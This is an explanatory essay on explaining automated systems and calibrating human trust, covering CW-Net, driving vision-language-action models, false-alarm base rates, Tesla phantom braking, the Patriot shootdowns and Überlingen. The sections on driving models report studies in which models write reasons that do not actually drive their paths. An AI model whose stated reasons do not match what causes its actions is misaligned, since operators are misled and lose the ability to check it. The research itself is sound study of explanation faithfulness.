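The team put CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver. In one case the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes this error to the planner's training data.

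In another case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account, but the display showed that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. The driver had been relying on two layers of protection near cyclists when there was only one, and became more careful after seeing the display. The driver could not have discovered the planner's error by watching the car, because it stopped correctly every time.

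In the remaining case, the display traced the car's behaviour to parked cars nearby.

These three cases come from an experimental planner that, according to Tomov, had notable gaps. The gaps made it a good choice for showing that explanations can expose faults, but we can't tell from three cases how often explanations would do so in a better planner.

The team also tested whether the explanations helped people without training predict the car's behaviour more accurately. The 2024 preprint reported one online study of 120 people. MIT News describes larger online studies for the Nature version, based on real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. It reports a significant improvement but does not give its size.

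In the preprint, the concepts themselves had a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Neither MIT News nor Tomov gives updated figures. If the averages held for a single concept, for every 100 scenes where it applied, CW-Net would detect it in 77 and wrongly report it in about 258 others, so a driver would soon stop reading the display.

But these figures compare the concepts with the scene, not with what caused the planner's decisions. That comparison measures how useful a concept is as a warning. It counted CW-Net's report of a stopped vehicle on the empty track as an error, though that report was the most useful thing the display could have shown. To measure faithfulness, engineers would have to change a concept's value and check whether the car's path changes as the explanation implies. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" needs to know whether the display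 is good at explaining the car's actions or at warning of what is on the road.

### What happens before the planner

A more basic limit is that CW-Net does not explain how the system detected a hidden hazard. In the preprint, other software labels the scene first and gives the planner a list of objects and their positions. CW-Net explains only what the planner did with that list.

When the car slowed beside the bus, CW-Net might have shown "close to pedestrian", and that might have been the true reason. Dolgov already knew that much from the log. He didn't know why the perception software had detected a pedestrian. That reason lay in the lidar returns, which a planner of this kind never receives. If the software had wrongly detected a pedestrian from a reflection, CW-Net would have shown the same words.

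Engineers could insert a similar list of concepts into the perception network, such as "movement under vehicle" or "echo off parked car". They would need labelled examples of each, and somebody would have to think of each concept first.

### Naming a pattern that has no word

People may have no name for some radar and infrared patterns, just as radiologists had none for whatever the X-ray networks used to predict race. For example, a network might learn that a certain flicker in the radar returns, spread over several frames and two parked cars, often precedes someone stepping out.

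In a planner like CW-Net, such a pattern can't affect the driving if no concept responds to it, so the car loses a warning that an ordinary network would have used. If the pattern slightly raises the value of a concept meant for something else, such as "close to parked vehicle", the car reacts but the driver gets the wrong reason. Engineers could add an unnamed concept for everything the named concepts leave out. That would keep the warning and avoid giving a false reason, but the display could then show only "other reason" in the cases where the driver most needs an explanation.

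Engineers could use later logs to find out what usually follows the pattern, then name it after that outcome and show the driver "something may come out on the right". This doesn't explain the evidence, but it tells the driver where to look. It works best for patterns with a single typical outcome. If the same flicker sometimes precedes a pedestrian and sometimes a car door opening, the name has to be vague enough to cover both.

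They could also find the pattern's physical source by deleting parts of the signal and rerunning the network, then name the pattern after that source. "Moving returns below the bus" is a faithful description that an engineer can use. Most drivers would have to learn what it implies, as a pilot learns what a shape on a weather radar implies. Some patterns may have no compact source, though, and even a search as thorough as the one for the X-ray networks' cue may not find anything short enough to name.

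### Driving models that write out their reasons

A model that writes sentences is not limited to a fixed list of concepts. Vision-language-action models for driving take in images and output both text about the scene and a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write a "chain of causation", such as a sentence explaining that the car is moving right because a truck is stopped on the left.

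The text appearing before the path doesn't show that it caused the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo produces its path. The language model processes the images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then writes its reason. A separate part generates the path, with access to the internal numbers computed for these inputs and for the written reason. It can therefore take the truck's position directly from the images and ignore the sentence about the truck. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls reasoning faithful only if the model uses it to generate the action, rather than merely producing both.

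Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 scenes and left out different information each time. They then scored each version's driving in simulation:

| Version of the model | Driving score over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasoning, own motion and route | 92.4 |
| No written reasoning | 92.6 |
| No written reasoning and no cameras | 92.5 |
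| Cameras and written reasoning, but not own motion or route | 79.2 |

When the team replaced the decision in the written reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, the score stayed almost the same, at 92.2. They concluded that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not cause the path.

The third row of the table weakens that conclusion. If a model without cameras scores as well as one with them, it must be possible to score well in most test scenes by continuing as before for three seconds, so neither images nor reasons can affect the score much. In another experiment, which doesn't have this weakness, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion and left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for, say, a left turn and then planned a right turn.

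In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that four finished models had written for a scene, then had each model produce a path from the edited text. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras to give a sense of scale. They also checked whether the path each model produced from its unedited reasoning went left or right as that reasoning said.

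The results for three of the models on the same set of real driving events were:

| Model | Average shift in path when the text gives a different decision | Average shift when the text is missing | Path goes to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m (10% of blanking the cameras) | 0.67 m (26%) | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m (15%) | 0.22 m (7%) | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m (19%) | under 0.01 m (0.2%) | 71 of 155 scenes |

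AutoVLA's written explanations usually match its path, but changing the decision stated in an explanation affects the path less than removing the explanation does. A driver who compared the explanations with the car's actions would find them accurate, even though the car would mostly have done the same thing if the text had stated the opposite decision. Agreement between text and action is therefore poor evidence that the text caused the action.

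Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the reverse. Its path stays the same without the text, but a contradictory sentence can shift the path. This is probably because the sentence normally repeats what the path generator already gets from the images. Calling the effect small may understate it, since the same edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 m on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

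The Alpamayo models look worst in the last column, having gone to the stated side only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. The measure is crude because it uses only the sideways position of the path's end, so a car that nudges left on a road bending right still counts as going right. This flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Alpamayo-1.5's paths for "left" and "right" ended only 0.01 m apart at the median.

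Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. In every case they examined, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned the object, so the explanations depend on the images. But the model's path did not always match the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car's driving and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. A model's score on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its paths (−0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, and a comparison between models can't show whether a particular model's text causes its path. In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning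 with contradictory reasoning, and its path did not change at all. Manalu and colleagues' result is better evidence because it comes from many scenes.

None of these experiments included a hidden hazard. The models in Manalu and colleagues' study work from camera images. Like Waymo's vision-language model, they would have had no access to the lidar trace beside the bus, but they could still have written a fluent reason for slowing down.

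### Training models to give better reasons

Part of the problem lies in the training text. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the explanations for their training scenes and gave it the path the human driver went on to take. Because GPT-4.1 was given the outcome and had to account for it, a model trained on its text may learn to justify actions instead of explaining them. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) describes a way to test this. The same model explains 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns, once with the recorded future path and once without it, while everything else stays the same.

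*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the training explanations from a rule-based planner instead. As the planner chooses a path, the software records the rules that applied, the safety checks and the scores, and converts this record into text. The explanation is therefore faithful to the planner. But the driving model trained on these examples is a separate system and can learn to reproduce both the path and the text without using one to produce the other. To check whether the model's path depends on its text, researchers would still have to edit the text and see whether the path changes.

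*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that when the developers rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasoning, the reasoning score rose, but the paths became less accurate and matched the reasoning less well. The developers therefore also reward consistency between the reasoning and the path. This should reduce open contradictions, though AutoVLA shows that a model's path can be consistent with its written reasoning without depending much on it.

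### What to put in the message

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the driver. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested explanations in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some drivers heard how it was about to act ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard nothing. Drivers who heard only "how" drove poorly, while those who heard only "why" drove better and liked the messages more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

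A driver can feel the car braking, so "The car is braking" adds little beyond a moment's notice. "Obstacle ahead" gives the driver something to look for and respond to. That message describes the road, not the software, so it would have helped just as much if the obstacle was there but the car had braked for some other reason.

The messages in Koo and colleagues' experiment were correct, and drivers could soon see what they referred to. The experiment therefore supports telling drivers about a real hazard, but it did not test what happens when the hazard stays hidden or does not exist.

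*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wrong explanations in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. Errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability. Participants also rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. This was reasonable, since a car that misdescribes the scene may also have misperceived it. But when a model's text only accompanies its path, the accuracy of the text is weak evidence of how well the model drives.

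A wrong explanation can lower people's trust in the car only if they notice that it is wrong. A passenger can see the mistake if the car reports a cyclist on an empty road, but not if it falsely reports a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. An error the passenger can't see may not reduce their trust at all.

### Whether the operator can check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalize this point in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). In many studies, people who received an AI system's advice with an explanation rarely decided better than the person or the system alone. Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer, and showing how the system reached the answer is not enough.

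A simple case is the claim that 8,633 is not prime. Anyone told that it equals 89 × 97 can confirm this by multiplying, without trusting the source or knowing how it found the factors. A full description of the search that found them would be faithful but much less useful. Fok and Weld add that for most decisions, no form of explanation makes the answer this easy to check.

CW-Net's display near the traffic cone passes their test because the driver, on reading "approaching stopped vehicle", can look ahead and see that the track is empty. The message "close to pedestrian" beside the bus fails it because the driver can't see behind the bus. A more detailed message, such as "lidar returns from moving feet under the bus", would give a better reason but wouldn't help much, because the driver can't check that either.

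Drivers can partly check some warnings about hidden hazards. They can often confirm a thermal camera's warning by looking at its image. A driver told to watch the gap under a bus might see a shoe. A message can also contain a prediction, such as "may step out on the right", which the driver can often check within two seconds. By then it is too late to help with the decision at hand, but the result can teach the driver something about the system.

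The main reply to Fok and Weld, whose argument concerns whether a single answer is right, is that explanations can also correct an operator's understanding of the system as a whole. The driver in the cyclist case could not verify the planner's internal reasons, but the display corrected the false belief that the planner was responding to cyclists, and the driver could use that knowledge at the next encounter. The online studies of CW-Net measured the same kind of benefit by asking participants to predict what the car would do. However, predicting that a car will brake beside a bus is different from knowing whether it should, so better predictions do not show that operators will make better decisions about when to override the car.

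Unlike Fok and Weld's argument, the reply also depends on the explanations being faithful. The factors of 8,633 are correct even if the machine guessed them. But a driver who learns how Alpamayo-1.5 behaves from its explanations would expect it to move left when it gives a reason for doing so, and it did so in fewer than half of the scenes.

An explanation that operators can't check can also help them with a single decision, if it sorts reliable actions from unreliable ones. Suppose a fleet's cars brake hard on motorways 600 times for hazards that their drivers can't see, and 60 of the hazards are real. The message is "lidar only" in 500 cases, of which 20 involve real hazards, and "lidar and radar" in the other 100, of which 40 do. Suppose also that accepting a false braking does 1 unit of harm and overriding a correct one does 10.

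Without the messages, drivers do best to accept every braking, which results in a total harm of 540, compared with 600 if they override every one. With the messages, they can override only the "lidar only" cases. The 20 hazards they then miss add 200 and the 60 false brakings they still accept add 60, for a total of 260. The message therefore cuts the harm by more than half even though no driver has verified anything, assuming it arrives in time to act on.

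Fok and Weld could answer that such a message works as a confidence score and not as an explanation, because "type A" and "type B" would do just as well. They would be right. For "lidar only" to be helpful, the driver also needs to know that it has meant a real hazard in 4% of cases, and they can't work that out from the message or from the view through the windscreen.

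## Whether operators trust warnings they cannot check

Hardly any driver knows how often a message such as "lidar only" has been right. Most have only a general feeling about the car, formed from earlier drives, other people's opinions and perhaps a story about feet under a bus. John Lee and Katrina See reviewed the research on this feeling in *Trust in automation* (2004) and concluded that it guides how people use a machine too complex for them to understand completely.

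### When trust fits the machine

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. A driver may trust the car's braking and still press the accelerator because a lorry is close behind.

Overtrust is trusting a machine more than its abilities warrant, and distrust is trusting it less. Lee and See use two terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) for the behaviour that can result. Misuse means relying on a machine when one shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting a machine that could have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated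 controllers.

Trust can also be accurate on average but of little use for a particular decision. In the earlier motorway example, a driver who correctly believed that one hard braking in ten was for a real hazard would still trust a "lidar only" braking (right in 4% of cases) as much as a "lidar and radar" one (40%). Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also distinguish trust in a particular function from trust in the whole machine, a distinction they call functional specificity. For someone deciding whether to override the system, calibrated trust has to mean relying on it to a degree that matches how often it is right in that situation.

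### Why most warnings of rare hazards are false

Suppose a hidden hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments of driving, and a detector catches 95% of these hazards. A million moments contain 100 hazards, so the driver gets 95 correct warnings. If the detector also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 moments, the driver gets 9,999 false warnings, so only 0.9% of warnings are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, the driver gets about 100 false warnings, and 49% of warnings are correct.

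The number of correct warnings for each false one is

*b* × *h* / ((1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the share of moments with a hazard (the base rate), *h* the share of hazards that the detector catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Because *b* is tiny, *f* has to be about as tiny before a driver has good reason to believe a warning. For warnings to be right 90% of the time in this example, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one moment in 95,000. Catching more hazards hardly helps. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that missed nothing would still be right only 1.0% of the time.

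If a moment lasts one second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm every 100 seconds, though that rate may look respectable in a laboratory test. How much operators should trust a warning also depends on where the detector is used, even if the detector stays the same. On streets where hazards are ten times rarer, the better detector's warnings are right 9% of the time instead of 49%.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that when the danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds give mostly false warnings, so operators often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made the same argument about collision warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites work by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an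 alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

A warning that is right 0.9% of the time may still justify slowing down gently, but a driver is correct to doubt that anyone is behind the bus.

### What drivers learn from repeated warnings

Drivers' responses to warnings depend on more than how often the warnings are correct. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, where each met 17 events on a city road. Five would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing, and the other twelve, such as a vehicle parking, needed no response.

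One group of 16 drivers had no warning system, and another heard an alarm only before the five dangerous events. The other two groups each heard 17 alarms, five of which (29%) were correct. In one of these groups, the 12 unneeded alarms came with the harmless events, so the drivers could work out what had caused them, while in the other they came at random. Half of the drivers in every group also did a distracting task on a touchscreen.

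The random alarms reduced the drivers' trust and their willingness to respond to later warnings. The unneeded alarms with a visible cause increased both, even though the two systems had the same record of 29%. This difference may be rational, because even an unneeded alarm that sounds when a vehicle parks shows the driver that the sensors detect vehicles and what sort of event sets off the alarm. Still, the result means that a designer can raise trust without making the warnings right more often.

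Lees and Lee classify alarms by whether the designers intended them, whether the driver can understand them and whether they help. A correct warning about a pedestrian behind a bus fits the type they call "incomprehensible", which is intended and useful but makes no sense to the driver. They expected that drivers who did not trust the system enough might ignore such an alarm, but they did not include one in the experiment. If the pedestrian stays behind the bus, the warning looks to the driver just like a random false alarm, the kind that lowered trust.

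Preventing a hazard hides it from the driver as well as from the engineers who label the logs, which slows the driver's learning about how reliable the warnings are. Suppose one car's warnings are right 49% of the time and another's 0.9%. If drivers could always see afterwards whether a hazard had been there, ten false warnings in a row would happen in the better car only about 0.1% of the time, so a driver who had ten in a row could be fairly sure of being in the worse car.

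If the hazards are hidden and only one in five of the real ones ever comes into view, a driver would see nobody after ten warnings in a row 36% of the time in the better car and 98% of the time in the worse one, and would learn very little from it. Lees and Lee cite a road test with 66 drivers in which a collision warning sounded about once every 100 miles, so ten warnings would take about 1,000 miles of driving.

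Drivers who obey the warnings learn even more slowly whether to trust them, because fewer of the hidden people then come into view. A driver who ignored every warning would get clearer evidence but would risk an accident.

### Displays of uncertainty and of other road users

Designers have tried to use displays to teach drivers what they can't easily learn from experience. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites mixed results from earlier studies. In one study, a simple humanlike symbol of the system's uncertainty increased people's trust and their awareness of the situation. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, people who were shown uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less.

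Neither result shows that trust became better calibrated, which would mean that it rose when the system was reliable and fell when it wasn't. A symbol that always raises trust may make people like the car more without helping them decide when to override it. The bars look more promising, because taking control early is right if the system is close to its limits. But people might also have done so because the bars made them distrust the system in general.

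Displays of what the car has detected raise the same difficulty. According to the same review, showing a miniature picture of the car's surroundings as its software interprets them can increase trust, as can showing the car's planned path. Showing the predicted paths of other road users increased people's mental effort. These findings don't show whether people could tell a correct display from a wrong one.

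That ability matters most when the display shows somebody the driver can't see. A figure drawn behind the bus shows the driver what the system has detected, but it looks equally convincing whether or not a person is there. To test whether such a display improves calibration, experimenters would have to show some figures where nobody is present, vary how often this happens, and check whether drivers adjust their trust to match. Adding the system's uncertainty to the figure might help, though according to one earlier study, abstract symbols can leave people unsure what the uncertainty is about.

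Recent experiments on automated driving also measure different things. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes an experiment that measured attitudes by having people watch two recorded drives by real automated cars and rate their trust after each. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes one that measured intentions. Researchers recruited licensed drivers online, gave them either a little or a lot of information from the car, and asked what they would do in scenarios such as another car cutting in on a busy motorway, where one option was to take over.

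*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because participants drove in a simulator and could switch the automation on and off. To make them take crashes seriously, the researchers offered a bonus, which they then paid to everyone. Trust requires vulnerability by Lee and See's definition, and the risk of losing a bonus is a weak substitute for the risk of hitting somebody. Most people also need time to form a view of a machine. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* brought 74 people back over three days, but that is still little experience compared with the 1,000 miles in the calculation above.

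### Braking with nothing in sight

Tesla owners have for years experienced braking with no visible cause, often called phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years by the time the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in all, without duplicates. Most of the reports came through Tesla, and none of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

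Drivers typically complained that their car had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or adaptive cruise control was on. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road and saw no vehicle in their lane that could have caused the braking. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* reports that many owners feared a rear-end crash. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the car.

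As far as the record shows, they were right to do so, because they could see that the lane ahead was empty. But the habit may carry over to places where they can't check. Someone who has learned on the motorway that unexplained braking is a false alarm may also press the accelerator when the car slows for a person hidden behind a bus. The complaints don't show how often this happens, but it is the kind of disuse one would expect from random false alarms.

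The number of complaints is also not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody has published how often the cars slowed down correctly. Publicity affects the number too. NHTSA noted that complaints to the agency rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The changes may have worked, but some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

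Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but NHTSA did not name a cause. It closed the case because the demonstrated danger was low, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Overtrust in Patriot had far worse results during the invasion of Iraq. This American air-defence system tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. MIT Technology Review reported in 2005 that the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

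On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. They fired, killing both men on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the crew had little information. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

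The crew did make one check, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The lack of a reply could have meant either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The aircraft could also have identified itself with a second, unencrypted set of codes, but the Patriot battery had not loaded them.

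The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked full information about the aircraft around them. They had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

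The US military's own inquiry found no negligence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post (2004) reported that the operators of two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The second battery's report must have looked like confirmation, but it added almost nothing if both batteries had made the same classification error. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary gave no reason for the batteries' mistake, so the summary does not settle whether they did. The investigators also found violations of procedure, so trust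 in the system was probably not the only cause.

The base rates were also unfavourable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units: the nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%, half the lower false-alarm rate in the worked example, yet 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. Counting any false classifications that did not lead to firing would make the system's record worse.

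The 11 engagements also show why it matters which function people trust. Nine of the ten objects that Patriot units engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the separate and much broader criteria for anti-radiation missiles would work.

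The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, looked for earlier causes. The general who asked for his assessment had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", but Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, since they had largely done what the Army had trained them to do. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, but the Army did not include this in the crews' training or procedures.

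## When a human override helps and when it does harm

Giving Patriot's operators more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended, saves lives only if they use it on the right occasions. By the rule from the bus example, with *p* the operator's probability that the hazard is real, *H* the cost of a missed hazard and *C* the cost of a needless action, cancelling is right only when

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*,

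which means that *p* has to be below *C* / (*C* + *H*). If a missed hazard costs 100 times as much as a needless action, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

The two detectors in the base-rate example, whose warnings were right 0.9% and 49% of the time, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Suppose each detector makes its car brake 10,000 times, and count a needless braking as one unit of harm and cancelling a needed one as 100. With the poorer detector, about 94 of the brakings are for real hazards. Accepting them all causes 9,906 units of harm and cancelling them all causes about 9,400, so cancelling is right, but only by 5%. With the better detector, about 4,870 are for real hazards, so accepting them all causes 5,130 units of harm and cancelling them all causes 487,000.

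The driver feels the same braking in both cars and seldom knows the false-alarm rate. Cancelling the braking would do far more harm with the better detector than good with the poorer one, so the driver would have to be about 99.9% sure of having the poorer detector before cancelling made sense.

This result depends heavily on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to brake needlessly. If it is only ten times as bad, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, the threshold rises to 9%. Cancelling is then clearly right with the poorer detector but still wrong with the better one.

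### Signals on one side, context on the other

So far the driver has had only the car's action to go on, but drivers often have information that the car lacks. The car has the lidar returns from under the bus, while the driver may understand that a police officer who can see behind the bus is waving the car through.

Suppose the car has the better detector, so there is about an even chance that it is braking for a real hazard. To bring *p* below 1%, the officer's gesture has to be about 95 times as likely when nobody is about to step out as when somebody is. A clear wave from an officer watching the gap could be strong enough evidence, but a vague wave from an officer looking the other way could not. If the car's software also recognised the gesture and braked anyway, the driver should not count the gesture again in full, because the braking already reflects it.

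Seeing an empty lane can easily justify an override on an open motorway in daylight, but beside the bus it gives no reason for one.

The studies of AI advice that Fok and Weld reviewed suggest that people don't reliably make such distinctions. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites research in which some decision-makers deferred to an AI system despite obvious mistakes, while others dropped an algorithm's advice after seeing it make minor ones. These findings concern advice in general, so they don't settle what happens when the person has a decisive fact that the system lacks. To test that, researchers would have to give people such a fact in only some trials, then check whether they override mainly in those trials.

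Engineers can also test whether an override helped by replaying the event without it. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) describes a test car in Mountain View, California, that began braking for a pedestrian entering a crosswalk. The test driver took over and braked too. The car stopped safely, but a vehicle changing lanes behind it ran into the back. When engineers replayed the event without the driver's intervention, the software also stopped the car before the crosswalk, braking slightly less hard and using a little more of the available distance.

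Waymo doesn't claim that this would have prevented the crash, and it considers the driver's decision entirely correct. The driver and the software agreed about the pedestrian, so the override changed only how hard the car braked. This is a single case that Waymo chose, so it can't show whether the company's drivers usually help. Replaying every override in a test fleet could show that, at least for hazards that later came into view.

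### Two aircraft over Überlingen

At Überlingen, a crew had to choose between a person's instruction and a machine's. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to detect a possible collision. It first announces the traffic. If the danger persists, it coordinates with the other aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

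| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs "climb" as the crew begins to descend | TCAS instructs "descend", and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instructs "increase descent" |
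| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official function on that flight, had pointed out twice that TCAS was telling them to climb. The first time, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

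No one involved had all the information. The controller didn't know that TCAS had given either crew an instruction. The Tupolev's crew had seen the other aircraft on their display and through the window, but they didn't consider that its crew had very probably received the opposite instruction from theirs. The controller had also told them that the traffic was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

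The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. Each aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet when they collided, so if only one had descended, they would have crossed about 1,110 feet apart. The Tupolev's crew followed a workable plan, but it conflicted with the one the Boeing's pilot was following. The usual override rule leaves out this danger because it is based on the assumption that cancelling an action affects only the system that proposed it.

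The crew's documents did not make clear whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator.

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do otherwise, unless that would be too dangerous. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also said that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

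Under this rule, pilots don't have to estimate *p* in the half-minute they may have. The rule suits TCAS because both aircraft transmit their altitude, which is much stronger evidence than a faint lidar trace, and because each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. The exception lets pilots act on information that TCAS may lack. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew could report its descent only by radio, and did so 23 seconds after the instruction.

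### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters takes over and pulls the aircraft up instead of instructing the pilot to do so. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

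Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would get in their way. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. A system that acted one second earlier would pull up 100 metres higher and interrupt some dives that the pilot had under control.

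Waiting also solves much of the problem that the pilot may know things the system doesn't. A pilot who has seen the ridge ahead and plans to clear it will normally pull up before the last possible moment. If the pilot hasn't done so by then, the hazard is very probably real, and the system can infer this without querying the pilot.

Pilots can still override Auto-GCAS, Defence Blog reports, but some are in no state to decide. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the system recovered an aircraft while its pilot was unconscious. Disorientation is harder to deal with, because a disoriented pilot can still override the system while mistaken about which way is up.

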